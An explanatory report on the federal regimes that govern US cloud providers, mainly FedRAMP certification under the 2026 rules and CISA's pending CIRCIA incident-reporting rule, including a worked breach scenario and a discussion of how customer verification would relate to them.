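# Federal rules that already govern US cloud providers, and what customer verification would add

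## Who regulates cloud providers in the United States, and for what?

A cloud provider, which official documents call a "cloud service provider", is a company that rents out computing, storage or software over a network. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest providers in the United States. Many smaller firms compete with them, and some rent out almost only graphics processors.

No single federal agency is responsible for regulating cloud providers, and Congress has never passed a general cloud law. At least seven agencies regulate them through five main regimes. Each regime is a set of duties imposed by one agency (or, in banking, by a few agencies acting together), with its own legal basis, definitions, deadlines and penalties.

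### What a cloud provider sells

The usual vocabulary for cloud computing comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) lists five characteristics: customers serve themselves on demand, reach the service over a network, share a pool of machines, scale their use up or down quickly, and pay or account for their metered use. It also sorts cloud services into three models, which differ in how much the customer controls.

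With software as a service, the customer uses an application that the provider runs, such as web-based email, and controls almost none of the underlying system. With platform as a service, the customer runs its own applications, while the provider manages the operating system and servers. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage and networking and runs whatever software it likes, often including the operating system.

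Most large providers sell all three, and it is not always clear which category a product belongs to. *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST 800-145* (Simmon, 2017) sets out guidance that NIST drafted for classifying them. The classification matters for regulation because a provider that controls more of a service tends to know more about how customers use it. A firm that runs its customers' email application knows a good deal about their use of it, while one that rents out bare processing power may know little beyond the account details, the bill and the amount of computing used. That is why proposals to make providers check their customers concentrate on IaaS.

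### One firm, several roles

A cloud provider's federal duties depend on the roles it plays, and a large provider may play several at once. If it sells storage to a federal department, it is a government contractor and needs approval under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). If its parent company trades on a stock exchange, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the parent to tell investors about serious risks and losses. If a bank moves its payment systems onto the provider's servers, the provider becomes a supplier to the bank, and bank regulators are concerned with whether an outage could stop payments.

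The same firm is also a critical-infrastructure operator. Federal policy counts information technology among 16 sectors whose failure would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health, according to the statute quoted in *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That role involves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Like almost any business, the provider also makes security promises to its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can hold it to them. A single data center break-in could trigger duties in all five roles, with different deadlines and audiences.

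A privately held firm that rents graphics processors to software startups, and has no government or bank customers, may sell the same product as the firm described above. But the SEC's disclosure rule does not apply to it, it does not need FedRAMP authorization, and bank examiners do not oversee it. It is still subject to the FTC's authority and, if it is large enough, would be covered by CISA's pending rule.

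Part of the explanation is that some of these agencies and laws are older than cloud computing. Congress created the FTC in 1914 and the SEC in 1934, and the law that lets regulators examine banks' suppliers dates from 1962, when those suppliers did work such as check sorting and bookkeeping. Of the five regimes, only FedRAMP began as a cloud program, and it binds only firms that want federal customers. According to *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research staff, another reason is that Congress grants authority one statute at a time and may split rulemaking, compliance and enforcement among different agencies. In cybersecurity, the report found "a fragmented architecture in which multiple agencies hold overlapping authorities".

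The CISA row in the table describes a proposed rule that does not yet bind any provider. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on November 10 that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA.

| Agency | Legal basis | What triggers the duty | What the provider must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP | FedRAMP Authorization Act (2022) | Offering a cloud service for federal agencies to use | Obtain FedRAMP certification (called authorization before the 2026 rules) and keep showing that the service is secure | Loss of certification, and with it federal customers; false statements can lead to fraud claims |
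| CISA | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA); rule not yet final | A covered cyber incident or a ransom payment, at a critical-infrastructure firm that exceeds the small-business size standard or meets sector criteria | Report the incident within 72 hours and the payment within 24 | Subpoena; referral to the Attorney General; suspension or debarment from federal contracts; criminal penalties for false statements |
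| SEC | Securities Exchange Act of 1934; disclosure rule of 2023 | Being a listed company; for incident reports, a material incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would weigh | Disclose the incident publicly within four business days of judging it material; describe cyber risk management every year | Civil penalties and court or agency orders |
| FTC | Section 5 of the FTC Act, against unfair or deceptive practices | Weak data security, or false promises about it | Keep security reasonable and statements true | Long-running orders, with fines for breaking them |
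| Bank regulators: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (a Treasury bureau), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Bank Service Company Act (1962); incident-notification rule of 2021 | Performing certain services for a bank | Accept examination of those services; tell bank customers promptly about serious disruptions | Orders against the provider are possible; regulators act mainly against the bank |

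The penalties differ in kind as much as in size. A provider that doesn't want federal business can ignore FedRAMP without penalty, but a publicly listed provider must follow the SEC's rule unless it leaves the public markets. Bank regulators influence providers largely indirectly, because a bank that fears its examiner will press its provider for better terms.

Cloud providers can have other federal duties. Defense contracts carry their own incident-reporting clauses, and federal health-privacy rules apply to providers that store patient records. Treasury sanctions bar every US firm from dealing with people and companies the department has blocked. Pending rules for contractors that hold sensitive government data would require breach reports within 72 hours, according to Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*.

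### How a federal rule is made

A federal rule binds a cloud provider only after it is final and has taken effect. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal rulemaking, an agency first publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments. After reading the comments and making changes, the agency publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later, according to the Congressional Research Service.

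An agency that can show good cause for skipping the first round of comments may issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, then collect comments and revise it later. The Commerce Department has issued many of its export controls this way, so it can impose new duties with little warning.

Significant rules also go through White House review before publication. Under a 1993 executive order, agencies send them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a small office within the president's budget office. It checks costs and benefits, circulates drafts to other agencies and can send a rule back. It normally has 90 days, during which outsiders may ask for meetings. Law firms encourage them to do so, and the "last call" in the title of Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* refers to this opportunity.

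CIRCIA shows how long the whole sequence can take. Congress passed the act in March 2022, CISA proposed its rule in April 2024, and CISA then missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for a final version. The rule reached the White House on October 1, 2026 and, according to Mascellino, was still there on November 10. For four and a half years, providers have known roughly what CISA would require but have not had to comply.

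The SEC and the FTC each have five members who vote on rules and major enforcement actions, whereas a cabinet department has one secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time. FTC commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains, and SEC commissioners serve for five years. By law, no more than three members of either commission can belong to the same party. Lawyers call such bodies independent because of limits on the president's power to remove their members for political reasons.

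That independence has shrunk quickly since February 2025, when an executive order ended the two commissions' exemption from White House review of their rules. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner over policy.

The reach of the ruling is not entirely settled. ABC News' *In major blow to independent agencies, Supreme Court upholds Trump firing* (2026) described it as striking down removal protections at more than two dozen agencies. The Congressional Research Service's more careful *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* says the Court dealt only with the FTC, though similar protections elsewhere now look precarious. The SEC's protection has an even weaker legal basis, because lawyers and courts had assumed it existed although the agency's founding statute does not explicitly provide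 it. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in a companion case, preserving its leaders' independence. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* attributes this to the Fed's singular role in monetary policy.

A president who wants the SEC and the FTC to align their rules that affect cloud providers with CISA's now has much more power to insist on it. But the statutes have not changed, so the SEC must still protect investors and the FTC must still protect consumers, regardless of who appoints or dismisses the commissioners.

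### Fragmentation, overlap, duplication and conflict

GAO distinguishes the first three of these four words, though people who complain about too many regulators often use all four interchangeably. It has built its yearly reports to Congress around those three since 2011, and its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) was the sixteenth. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide for auditors and policymakers, defines fragmentation as more than one agency working "in the same broad area of national need" where there is room to improve the service. Overlap means that agencies or programs have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. Duplication means that two or more of them do the same things or provide the same services for the same beneficiaries.

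GAO had government programs in mind, such as food aid or help for the homeless, and a regulated company is hardly a beneficiary. The terms carry over to regulation with a small adjustment:

- *Fragmentation*: several agencies work in the same broad area. CISA, the SEC, the FTC and the bank regulators all have some say over the security of one large cloud provider.
- *Overlap*: agencies with similar goals place similar duties on the same firms. The Defense Department already requires its cloud contractors to report cyber incidents, and CISA's rule would require many of the same companies to report them too.
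- *Duplication*: the same firm has to give the same information, or pass the same check, more than once. A provider with contracts at the State and Transportation departments sends each of them the same security plan.
- *Conflict*: a firm cannot meet both of two duties, or they pull it in opposite directions. A rule that made providers store customers' identity documents for years would pull against the FTC's view that companies should not keep personal data longer than they need it.

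GAO treats fragmentation, overlap and duplication as a continuum, on which the first two can be early signs of the third but don't always lead to it. GAO also accepts in its guide that involving several agencies may be "appropriate or beneficial" where a problem is large or complex, and cloud regulation gives some support to this view. A bank examiner who worries about a payments outage and an SEC lawyer who worries about misled shareholders want different things from the same company, so it isn't obvious that merging their work would save much.

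Evidence of overlap is easier to collect than evidence of duplication. In its July 2026 inventory of 117 cybersecurity regulations, GAO called rules potentially duplicative when they contained the same type of reporting requirement. That test can find overlap, but establishing duplication would require showing that one firm falls under both rules and that both agencies ask it for the same facts.

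The word "conflict" also needs care, because officials use it loosely. In June 2024 testimony, GAO cited four federal agencies whose data-security requirements for states conflicted. Many of those conflicts were differences in settings, such as how many failed logins should lock an account. A state can usually meet both requirements by adopting the strictest number, though doing so is a nuisance and may cost money. In the hardest conflicts, it is impossible to meet both requirements.

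Customer verification, also known as know-your-customer, would require a provider to establish who its customers are and, in some versions, who owns them and what they use the computing for. The federal rules that providers face are already fragmented, and this requirement might duplicate or conflict with them. Harmonization (making definitions, deadlines, forms or standards consistent across agencies) or a single lead agency might reduce the burden.

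## What must a provider do to sell cloud services to federal agencies?

A federal agency putting its data on a commercial cloud service generally has to choose one that FedRAMP has certified. Under the FedRAMP statute, which includes the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out when agencies need FedRAMP approval. Although the legal duty is the agency's, the provider does most of the work.

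A provider needs FedRAMP certification before an agency can use its cloud service, but not to bid on a contract. The Department of Veterans Affairs clarified in July 2026 that a vendor can win a cloud contract without already holding certification, as Edwards reported in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (2026).

### From a memo to a statute

The federal chief information officer, an OMB official, started FedRAMP with a memorandum issued on December 8, 2011. The program was meant to assess a cloud product once, so that each agency would not have to examine it from scratch. It operated under that memo for eleven years. Congress wrote it into law in the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which President Biden signed on December 23, 2022, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Codified* (2023). The Act covers only services that process unclassified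 information and places FedRAMP in the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing.

In July 2024 OMB replaced the 2011 memo with M-24-15. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* lists OMB's goals: certify many more services, automate the handling of assessments, and stop pushing commercial providers to build separate government versions of their products. In March 2025 GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. After a year of pilots and public comment, the program released the resulting Consolidated Rules for 2026 on June 24, 2026, and announced them the next day in a blog post, *Propelling Change* (2026).

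### Who assesses, who certifies and who decides

A provider starts by drawing a boundary around the product it wants to sell. The boundary includes all the machines, software, staff and policies likely to handle agencies' data or affect its security. The provider then assembles evidence of how it protects them, and usually hires an independent assessor that FedRAMP recognizes.

The assessor checks the evidence, but FedRAMP makes the final assessment and grants the certification. It does both under the direction of the FedRAMP Board, a panel of federal officials that the Act created.

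Before an agency can use a certified service, a senior official at the agency must approve the agency's own system that will rely on it, a decision called an authorization to operate. FedRAMP certifies the product, while the agency accepts the risk of its particular use, including the information it will store there, the settings it chooses and the other systems it connects. Two agencies could buy the same certified storage, one for public maps and the other for medical records, and reasonably reach different decisions.

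According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, "far too many people both inside and outside government" mistakenly believed that a FedRAMP authorization meant the whole government had accepted a product's risks. FedRAMP now uses the word "certification" partly to end that confusion.

The agency must keep monitoring its own system after approval, and auditors have found agencies weak at this. GAO made 12 recommendations in June 2026 on cloud monitoring and incident response at the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration, as Edwards reported in *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (2026). A March 2026 report from the council of federal inspectors general described many similar failures, according to FedRAMP.

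### The presumption of adequacy

The Act's most important provision for providers is the "presumption of adequacy". Under 44 U.S.C. § 3613, the security assessment in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate for use in an agency authorization to operate". Before starting work on a cloud product, an agency must check whether FedRAMP has already approved it. If so, the agency must reuse the existing assessment "to the extent practicable", and must give its reasons in writing if it finds the material seriously deficient.

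An agency must presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate, but it remains responsible for complying with federal information-security law, and its head can decide that there is a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond FedRAMP's. The presumption covers only the assessment, so the agency can accept every finding and still conclude that the product is wrong for its purposes.

Under the 2026 rules, an agency may not demand extra information from a certified provider unless the agency's head, or someone with delegated authority, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP (FedRAMP, 2026). Agencies may still ask ordinary questions about the existing material without meeting these conditions. If agencies comply, the State and Transportation departments can both read the same package instead of each requesting its own security plan.

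It is difficult to establish whether agencies do comply. Section 3613 contains no penalty for an agency that asks for more, and FedRAMP stopped publishing figures on reuse in July 2026, according to its changelog (2026). The presumption also ends on December 23, 2027, five years after the Act was signed, when a repeal written into the Act takes effect. OMB could presumably continue the program by memo, as it did before 2022, but without new legislation agencies would no longer have a statutory duty to presume an assessment adequate.

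### Classes and paths under the 2026 rules

FedRAMP used to sort services into low, moderate and high impact levels. The Consolidated Rules replace these with four classes, A to D. An impact level describes how badly an agency would suffer if one of its own systems failed, while a class describes how much assurance a provider gives its customers. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* explains that the two correspond only loosely, because an agency can use a lower-class service for a limited part of a more sensitive system.

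A provider also has to choose between two types of certification. The older type, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalog of security controls and relies mainly on documented plans, while the newer type, 20x, relies mainly on measured results.

| Class | Rough predecessor | Adequate for | Under 20x | Under Rev5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "FedRAMP Ready", a preliminary status | Most non-sensitive uses | Open since August 3, 2026 | Not available |
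| B | Low | Most low-impact uses | Open since August 31, 2026 | Agency sponsor generally required |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact uses | Open since August 31, 2026 | Agency sponsor generally required |
| D | High | Most unclassified uses | Pilot planned for late 2026, formal opening for 2027 | Agency sponsor required |

The biggest practical difference is that Rev5 normally requires an agency sponsor and 20x does not. Under Rev5, a provider normally has to find an agency willing to authorize the service before putting it forward for certification. That is awkward for a newcomer, which may need certification to attract its first federal customer. Under 20x, FedRAMP certifies the service directly. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path* also describes a temporary exception under Rev5 for providers that lost a sponsor during the contract cuts of 2025 and early 2026, or had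 completed an earlier readiness review.

Class A is easier still, because a provider can apply with a SOC 2 Type II report, a standard commercial audit of whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. This is a modest form of reciprocity, since a federal program is accepting a check that a private auditor made for other customers. Class A is meant to be temporary, so once a federal customer uses the service, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher, according to FedRAMP (2026).

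Providers used to submit long security plans in Word and Excel, but they now have to supply most of the package as structured data, usually in JSON, which software can read and check. Under 20x, the core of the package is a set of "Key Security Indicators". One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires a provider to keep reviewing whether its staff training is effective, where a written description of the course might once have been enough. When the rules call for a factual record of a system's state, the provider has to take it directly from the system and cannot use text from generative AI.

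Providers keep this material in an online "trust center" that agencies can consult. A provider that denies an agency access must tell FedRAMP within five business days.

A provider loses its FedRAMP status if it neglects "ongoing certification", which FedRAMP formerly called continuous monitoring. Every three months, the provider must report changes to the service, weaknesses it has decided to accept, and any reportable incidents. It also undergoes an independent assessment each year. Providers must look for vulnerabilities and fix them on a schedule that depends on how dangerous they are. For Class A, FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) recommends testing a sample of machines every 14 days. It also recommends taking no more than four days to at least partly fix the most serious internet-facing flaws that an attacker could probably exploit.

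Existing providers do not have to change everything at once. Some rules have their own dates, including a deadline of December 7, 2026 for those on vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. The main dates, from FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* and its page on the 2026 changes, are these:

- **July 4, 2026:** New applicants for 20x must follow the Consolidated Rules.
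- **January 1, 2027:** New Rev5 applicants must follow them too, and FedRAMP begins enforcing them against services that already hold certification, subject to grace periods.
- **June 11, 2027:** FedRAMP stops accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications.
- **February 1, 2028:** The last grace periods end. Any service that is not fully following the rules loses its certification.
- **December 31, 2028:** Existing Rev5 certifications remain active until at least this date, unless FedRAMP receives other instructions. The 2026 rules expire no later than the same day, and providers will have to adopt their successors.

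The only penalty FedRAMP imposes for missing a deadline is publicly revoking the provider's certification. The provider can regain it by showing that it now follows the rules.

### Reporting incidents

Federal law broadly defines an incident as an event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. Violations of law or security policy, and imminent threats of them, also count. But a provider has to report an incident to FedRAMP and its agency customers only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. FedRAMP (2026) defines this data as the material that agencies and their users put into the service, excluding account information and usage statistics.

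An outage that doesn't expose or alter anything is therefore not reportable in this sense. Providers in Classes B to D must instead run a status page that shows whether core services have been available over at least the past 30 days.

The provider next estimates the severity on a scale from N1 to N5. An N1 incident has a minimal effect, such as slower performance that only some users notice. An N3 incident has a disruptive effect on one agency, such as many users losing the service for less than a day or a large amount of data being compromised. In an N5 incident, more than one agency has lost the service for most users or had most of its data compromised. A provider may skip the estimate, but it must then meet the N5 deadlines for everything.

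The table gives the deadlines in FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication*. For Class A, only the final report is mandatory and the other deadlines are recommendations.

| Class | First report, N3 to N5 | First report, N1 and N2 | Updates, N3 to N5 | Final report, N3 to N5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 hours | 1 business day | 1 business day | 3 business days |
| B | 6 hours | 1 business day | 1 business day | 3 business days |
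| C | 1 hour | 24 hours for N2, 1 business day for N1 | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| D | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 3 hours | 3 hours |

Providers previously had one hour to report a security incident of any severity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The new deadlines are longer for Classes A and B and much shorter for serious incidents in Class D.

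The fifteen-minute deadline is less strict than it sounds, because the clock starts only once the provider has concluded that the incident is reportable and, if it chooses to, rated the severity, rather than when it detects a break-in. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) acknowledges that hours or even days may pass before the clock starts. The rules call for a "prompt" evaluation but set no time limit. FedRAMP says that a provider that regularly waited days would not be violating the procedures, though it would probably alarm its customers.

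The first report should include a description and timeline of the incident, the likely effect on agencies, a recovery plan and a list of the agencies affected, as far as the provider knows them. The provider emails the report to FedRAMP, sends it to each affected agency under that agency's own reporting procedure, and posts an update in its trust center. A breach that affects 20 agencies could therefore mean following 20 procedures under FedRAMP alone.

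FedRAMP no longer expects providers to report incidents involving agencies directly to CISA. It initially proposed to keep that requirement, but dropped it after commenters pointed out that a provider cannot tell how serious a loss is for an agency, since stolen files might be copies of public documents or highly sensitive. The affected agency now has to make that judgment and inform CISA, although some older contracts may still require the provider to report directly.

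The pending CIRCIA rule will separately set what a provider must report to CISA. FedRAMP describes CIRCIA as "entirely unrelated" because CIRCIA covers incidents in a company's own operations, whether or not the company has federal customers.

The new incident rules have applied to new 20x applicants since July 4, 2026. They become mandatory for Rev5 services on January 1, 2027, with a grace period until June 1. Providers may take longer to comply, since FedRAMP found that most were not properly following the old procedures.

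### Cost, time and the number of certified services

In October 2024, final authorization was taking more than a year and sometimes almost two, according to FedRAMP (2025). Just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. The program was explaining why it needed an overhaul, so it had reason to stress its failures, but that total is low for a market with thousands of cloud products.

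It is too early to say how much 20x will speed up certification. By November 3, 2026, seven services held Class A certifications and one, from the AI search company Perplexity, held a full Class C certification, as Will reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (2026). No service had a full 20x certification in Class B or D. Another 12 had Class B certifications from the pilot phase, and a little over a dozen, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, had pilot Class C certifications. Nearly 100 products were still in the process.

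Perplexity received its certification about nine weeks after FedRAMP opened the Class C pipeline. That is far less than a year, but it doesn't include the time the company spent preparing, and one early success is weak evidence of how FedRAMP will handle a hundred applicants. FedRAMP has said that agencies already use the pilot products widely, but concedes that it lacks the data to show this.

FedRAMP's guidance describes the effort involved but gives no prices. According to FedRAMP, Rev5 has typically required a provider to build a separate government version of its product, known as a "gov cloud", with its own infrastructure and compliance staff. A large provider can spread that expense over many federal contracts, while a small one may have to pay it before winning any. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Type* calls 20x the "fastest, cheapest, and best" route for services that run on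 infrastructure FedRAMP has already certified. That is plausible, since such a service needs less new evidence and no sponsor, but FedRAMP is describing its own new product. FedRAMP did not ask for public comment on the reporting of assessment costs until January 2026, which suggests it had no systematic figures before then.

### What FedRAMP does not examine

FedRAMP certifies specific products rather than whole companies. A provider with a certified storage service might also sell dozens of services that no FedRAMP assessor has examined. Within a certified product, the assessment covers only the resources likely to handle federal data or affect the security of that data. FedRAMP does not cover software that an agency installs and runs on its own machines.

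The assessment also covers only the provider's security, not the identity of its other customers. The quarterly report must list every agency that uses the product directly, but FedRAMP does not require the provider to name anyone else. Login controls, a normal part of any security assessment, confirm that a person is entitled to use an account, but not who owns the company that opened it or what that company does with the computing power it rents.

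Under the Act, OMB's yearly report to Congress on FedRAMP may cover disclosures by cloud providers that foreign entities own them. The Act has no equivalent provision for the people and companies that rent from those providers.

This gap could matter more as 20x spreads. OMB wants agencies to use ordinary commercial services instead of separate government versions, so more federal data is likely to be stored on infrastructure that the provider also rents to the public. Renting processors there to a customer who used a false name would not alone put the provider's certification at risk. A provider that had to verify its customers would collect information that FedRAMP does not require.

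## Which cyber incidents must a provider report to CISA?

A cloud provider does not yet have to report any cyber incidents to CISA, though it can report a break-in voluntarily. CIRCIA places no duty on private companies until CISA's rule takes effect. The White House was still reviewing the final version on November 10, 2026, and the normal review period runs until December 30. Wiley Rein noted in October that the text was not public. The best guide to what providers will have to do is therefore CISA's April 2024 proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*.

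CISA wants incident reports so it can warn other likely victims while an attack is still spreading. Nick Andersen, its acting director, has called the goal "a robust national early warning capability", according to CyberScoop's *Industry's message on CIRCIA* (2026).

### What Congress fixed and what it left to CISA

The act itself gives a covered entity (a company or other body that has to report) 72 hours to report a covered cyber incident after it reasonably believes one has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it. The entity must also send updates when it learns something substantially new.

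CISA cannot change these deadlines by rule, but speakers at its public meetings in June 2026 complained about the 72-hour deadline. According to Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, CISA replied that a company with few facts can file what it has and add the rest later.

Congress also wrote the main enforcement powers and confidentiality protections into the statute. It left CISA to decide which organizations within the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors are covered, which incidents are serious enough to report, and what a report must contain. Most of the argument since 2024 has been about those three decisions, because they determine how many companies will have to report and how much work each report takes.

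### Which providers the proposal covers

Under the proposal, a company in a critical-infrastructure sector is a covered entity if it exceeds the Small Business Administration's small-business size standard for its industry, or if it meets any of the listed sector criteria, whatever its size. The large cloud providers are covered by size alone.

Three of the sector criteria matter to smaller providers:

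- **Federal customers.** The company knowingly provides or supports information technology for the federal government. A ten-person firm with one agency contract meets this criterion.
- **Privileged software.** The company developed, and still sells, licenses or maintains, software that has certain sensitive properties or depends directly on a component that has them. Examples are running with elevated privileges, controlling access to data, and having direct access to computing or networking resources.
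- **Defense work.** The company is a contractor or subcontractor that already has to report cyber incidents to the Defense Department.

The software criterion is the hardest to apply to a cloud provider. CISA seems to have written it with software makers in mind, but the program a provider uses to create servers and assign them to customers has direct access to computing resources almost by definition. Read literally, the criterion could cover a small private firm that rents out graphics processors and wrote its own control software, even if the firm has no federal customers. It might not cover a similar firm that licensed its control software.

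None of the criteria names cloud providers. The proposal defines "cloud service provider", borrowing NIST's definition of cloud computing, but it uses the term to describe incidents that the provider's *customers* must report.

### What makes an incident "substantial"

A covered cyber incident is a "substantial" one that a covered entity experiences. To qualify as a cyber incident at all, an event must actually jeopardize information or an information system, without lawful authority. An imminent threat is not enough, although it would be under the broader definition that applies to federal agencies. The incident is substantial if it leads to any one of these results:

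- **Security loss:** a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the entity's information system or network.
- **Safety:** a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operational systems and processes.
- **Disruption:** a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods or services.
- **Access through a supplier:** unauthorized access to its system or network, or to nonpublic information there, through the compromise of a cloud provider, another hosting or managed service provider, or the supply chain.

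The security-loss and safety tests specify thresholds ("substantial" and "serious"). The disruption test does not, although Fein and colleagues paraphrase it as "significant operational disruption". CISA's examples suggest it would not want a report about a two-minute outage. One example, quoted in Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*, is a denial-of-service attack (flooding a system with traffic) that makes a service unavailable to customers "for an extended period of time".

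The supplier test has no threshold either. Its wording appears to require a report even if an intruder who gets into a company's systems through its cloud provider reads only one nonpublic file. Had the intruder guessed an employee's password instead, the company would have to report only if the loss was substantial or another test applied. CISA's example of a supplier incident is an intruder who enters business systems with credentials stolen from a managed service provider, a firm that runs computer systems for its customers.

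The proposal excludes lawful government activity, such as a search under a warrant, and security tests that a system's owner requested. It also excludes a mere threat to disrupt a system in order to extort money.

Some fears about this definition look exaggerated. Tim Pospisil, chief security officer of Nebraska Public Power District, worried at a public meeting about having to report "every time some foreign entity tickles our firewall", even with just a ping. A ping does not ordinarily jeopardize anything and would not produce any of the four results. Clark Hill's *CISA Regulations Regarding Cybersecurity Incidents and Critical Infrastructure Proceeding* (2026) describes a more serious concern, about false alarms. A company may take longer than 72 hours to establish whether a failure was an attack or a broken machine. The 72 hours start only at "reasonable belief", which helps, but a cautious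 company will probably report before it knows the cause.

The definition probably excludes attacks on third parties that customers launch from rented servers, which matter a great deal for customer verification. Suppose a criminal rents servers under a false name, pays the bill and uses them to attack a hospital. The hospital has experienced a cyber incident, but the provider probably has not, because its own systems worked as intended and nobody broke into them. The provider would then have nothing to report to CISA about the attack, and the proposal would not require it to find out who the customer was.

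### One intrusion, many reports

Under the supplier test, a single break-in at a provider can lead many companies to file reports. In one hypothetical case, an intruder steals an administrator's password on a Sunday night from a large IaaS provider whose customers run their own software on rented servers. The intruder uses the password to enter the servers of 300 customers and copies files from most of them. The table shows how the 2024 proposal would apply to the provider and five of its customers.

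| Organization | What happened to it | Report to CISA? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider | Intruder used its administrative system to reach customers' servers | Yes | Covered by size; substantial loss of confidentiality |
| Hospital with 300 beds | Intruder copied patient records | Yes | Hospitals with at least 100 beds are covered; access came through a cloud provider |
| School district with 5,000 students | Intruder opened staff files | Yes | Districts with at least 1,000 students are covered; access came through a cloud provider |
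| Bank | Intruder deleted the servers behind its mobile app | Yes | Banks are covered; the attack disrupted its services |
| Another bank | Intruder never reached its servers | No | No access and no disruption |
| Bakery with 12 employees | Intruder copied its recipes | No | Small business that meets no sector criterion |

If 120 of the 300 customers are covered entities, CISA receives 121 initial reports about one stolen password, including the provider's. Each organization must report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has had a covered incident. A provider that forms that belief on Monday at noon must report by Thursday at noon. If it tells the hospital on Wednesday at noon, and the hospital had no earlier reason to suspect anything, the hospital has until Saturday at noon.

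The proposal does not require the provider to tell the hospital anything, so customers will have to rely on their contracts or on some other law. Fein and colleagues advise companies to rewrite supplier contracts to require prompt notice of incidents the companies may have to report. A small provider that CISA's rule does not cover could therefore still face a reporting deadline under its customers' contracts.

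Most of the 120 customers would know little about the password or how the intruder moved around. The proposal requires information only "to the extent such information is available and applicable", so a customer could leave much of the form blank. A customer could also authorize the provider to file on its behalf. The provider would then have to confirm that each customer had expressly authorized the filing, and each customer would remain responsible if the report was late or missing.

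CISA would receive 121 reports about the same password, but each would come from a different organization, and some of the information would be new. An IaaS provider may know which server the intruder entered without knowing that a hospital keeps its patient records there. Only the hospital can say what it lost and whether it had to cancel surgeries. The case for separate reports is weaker when the customer can add only its name, which may be common in attacks on software services that the provider runs entirely by itself.

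An organization that pays a ransom must report the payment even if the attack was too minor to count as a covered incident. If the provider paid on the hospital's behalf, the hospital would have to report the payment, and the provider would have to tell the hospital about that duty.

### What a report contains

A company would use the proposed form to identify the affected systems, including their technical details and physical locations, and to give the dates when the incident began and was detected. It would describe the weakness exploited, the attacker's methods, its own defenses, the effect on its operations and its response so far. It would also submit any sample it had of the malicious software and any information that might identify the attacker. A report on a ransom payment would add the amount, the payment instructions and whether paying had worked.

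The company must keep sending updates until it tells CISA the incident is over and fully resolved. It must also preserve relevant records, such as logs, forensic images and messages from the attacker, for at least two years after its last required report. It does not have to create records it never had. For a provider, storing complete images of many affected servers for two years could cost more than filling in the form.

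Industry groups at the June meetings objected most to having to describe their defenses. They argued that a collection of reports on American infrastructure's security measures and unrepaired weaknesses would attract attackers. According to Fein and colleagues, CISA told the groups it was open to suggestions for cutting the list. Meanwhile, CISA has been adding detail to the incident form it already uses. Mascellino reported in November that the form now draws on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods.

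### Protections for companies that report

CIRCIA gives companies reasons to be frank in their reports. The reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and similar state laws, so journalists and competitors cannot use those laws to obtain them. Filing a report does not waive legal privilege. Nobody can sue a company for filing, and courts cannot admit as evidence the report or drafts written solely to prepare it.

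Federal, state and local agencies may not use information obtained *solely* through a CIRCIA report to regulate the company that filed it, including through an enforcement case. This ban does not apply if the agency lets companies meet its own reporting requirement by filing with CISA. Agencies may also use reports to help write general cybersecurity rules.

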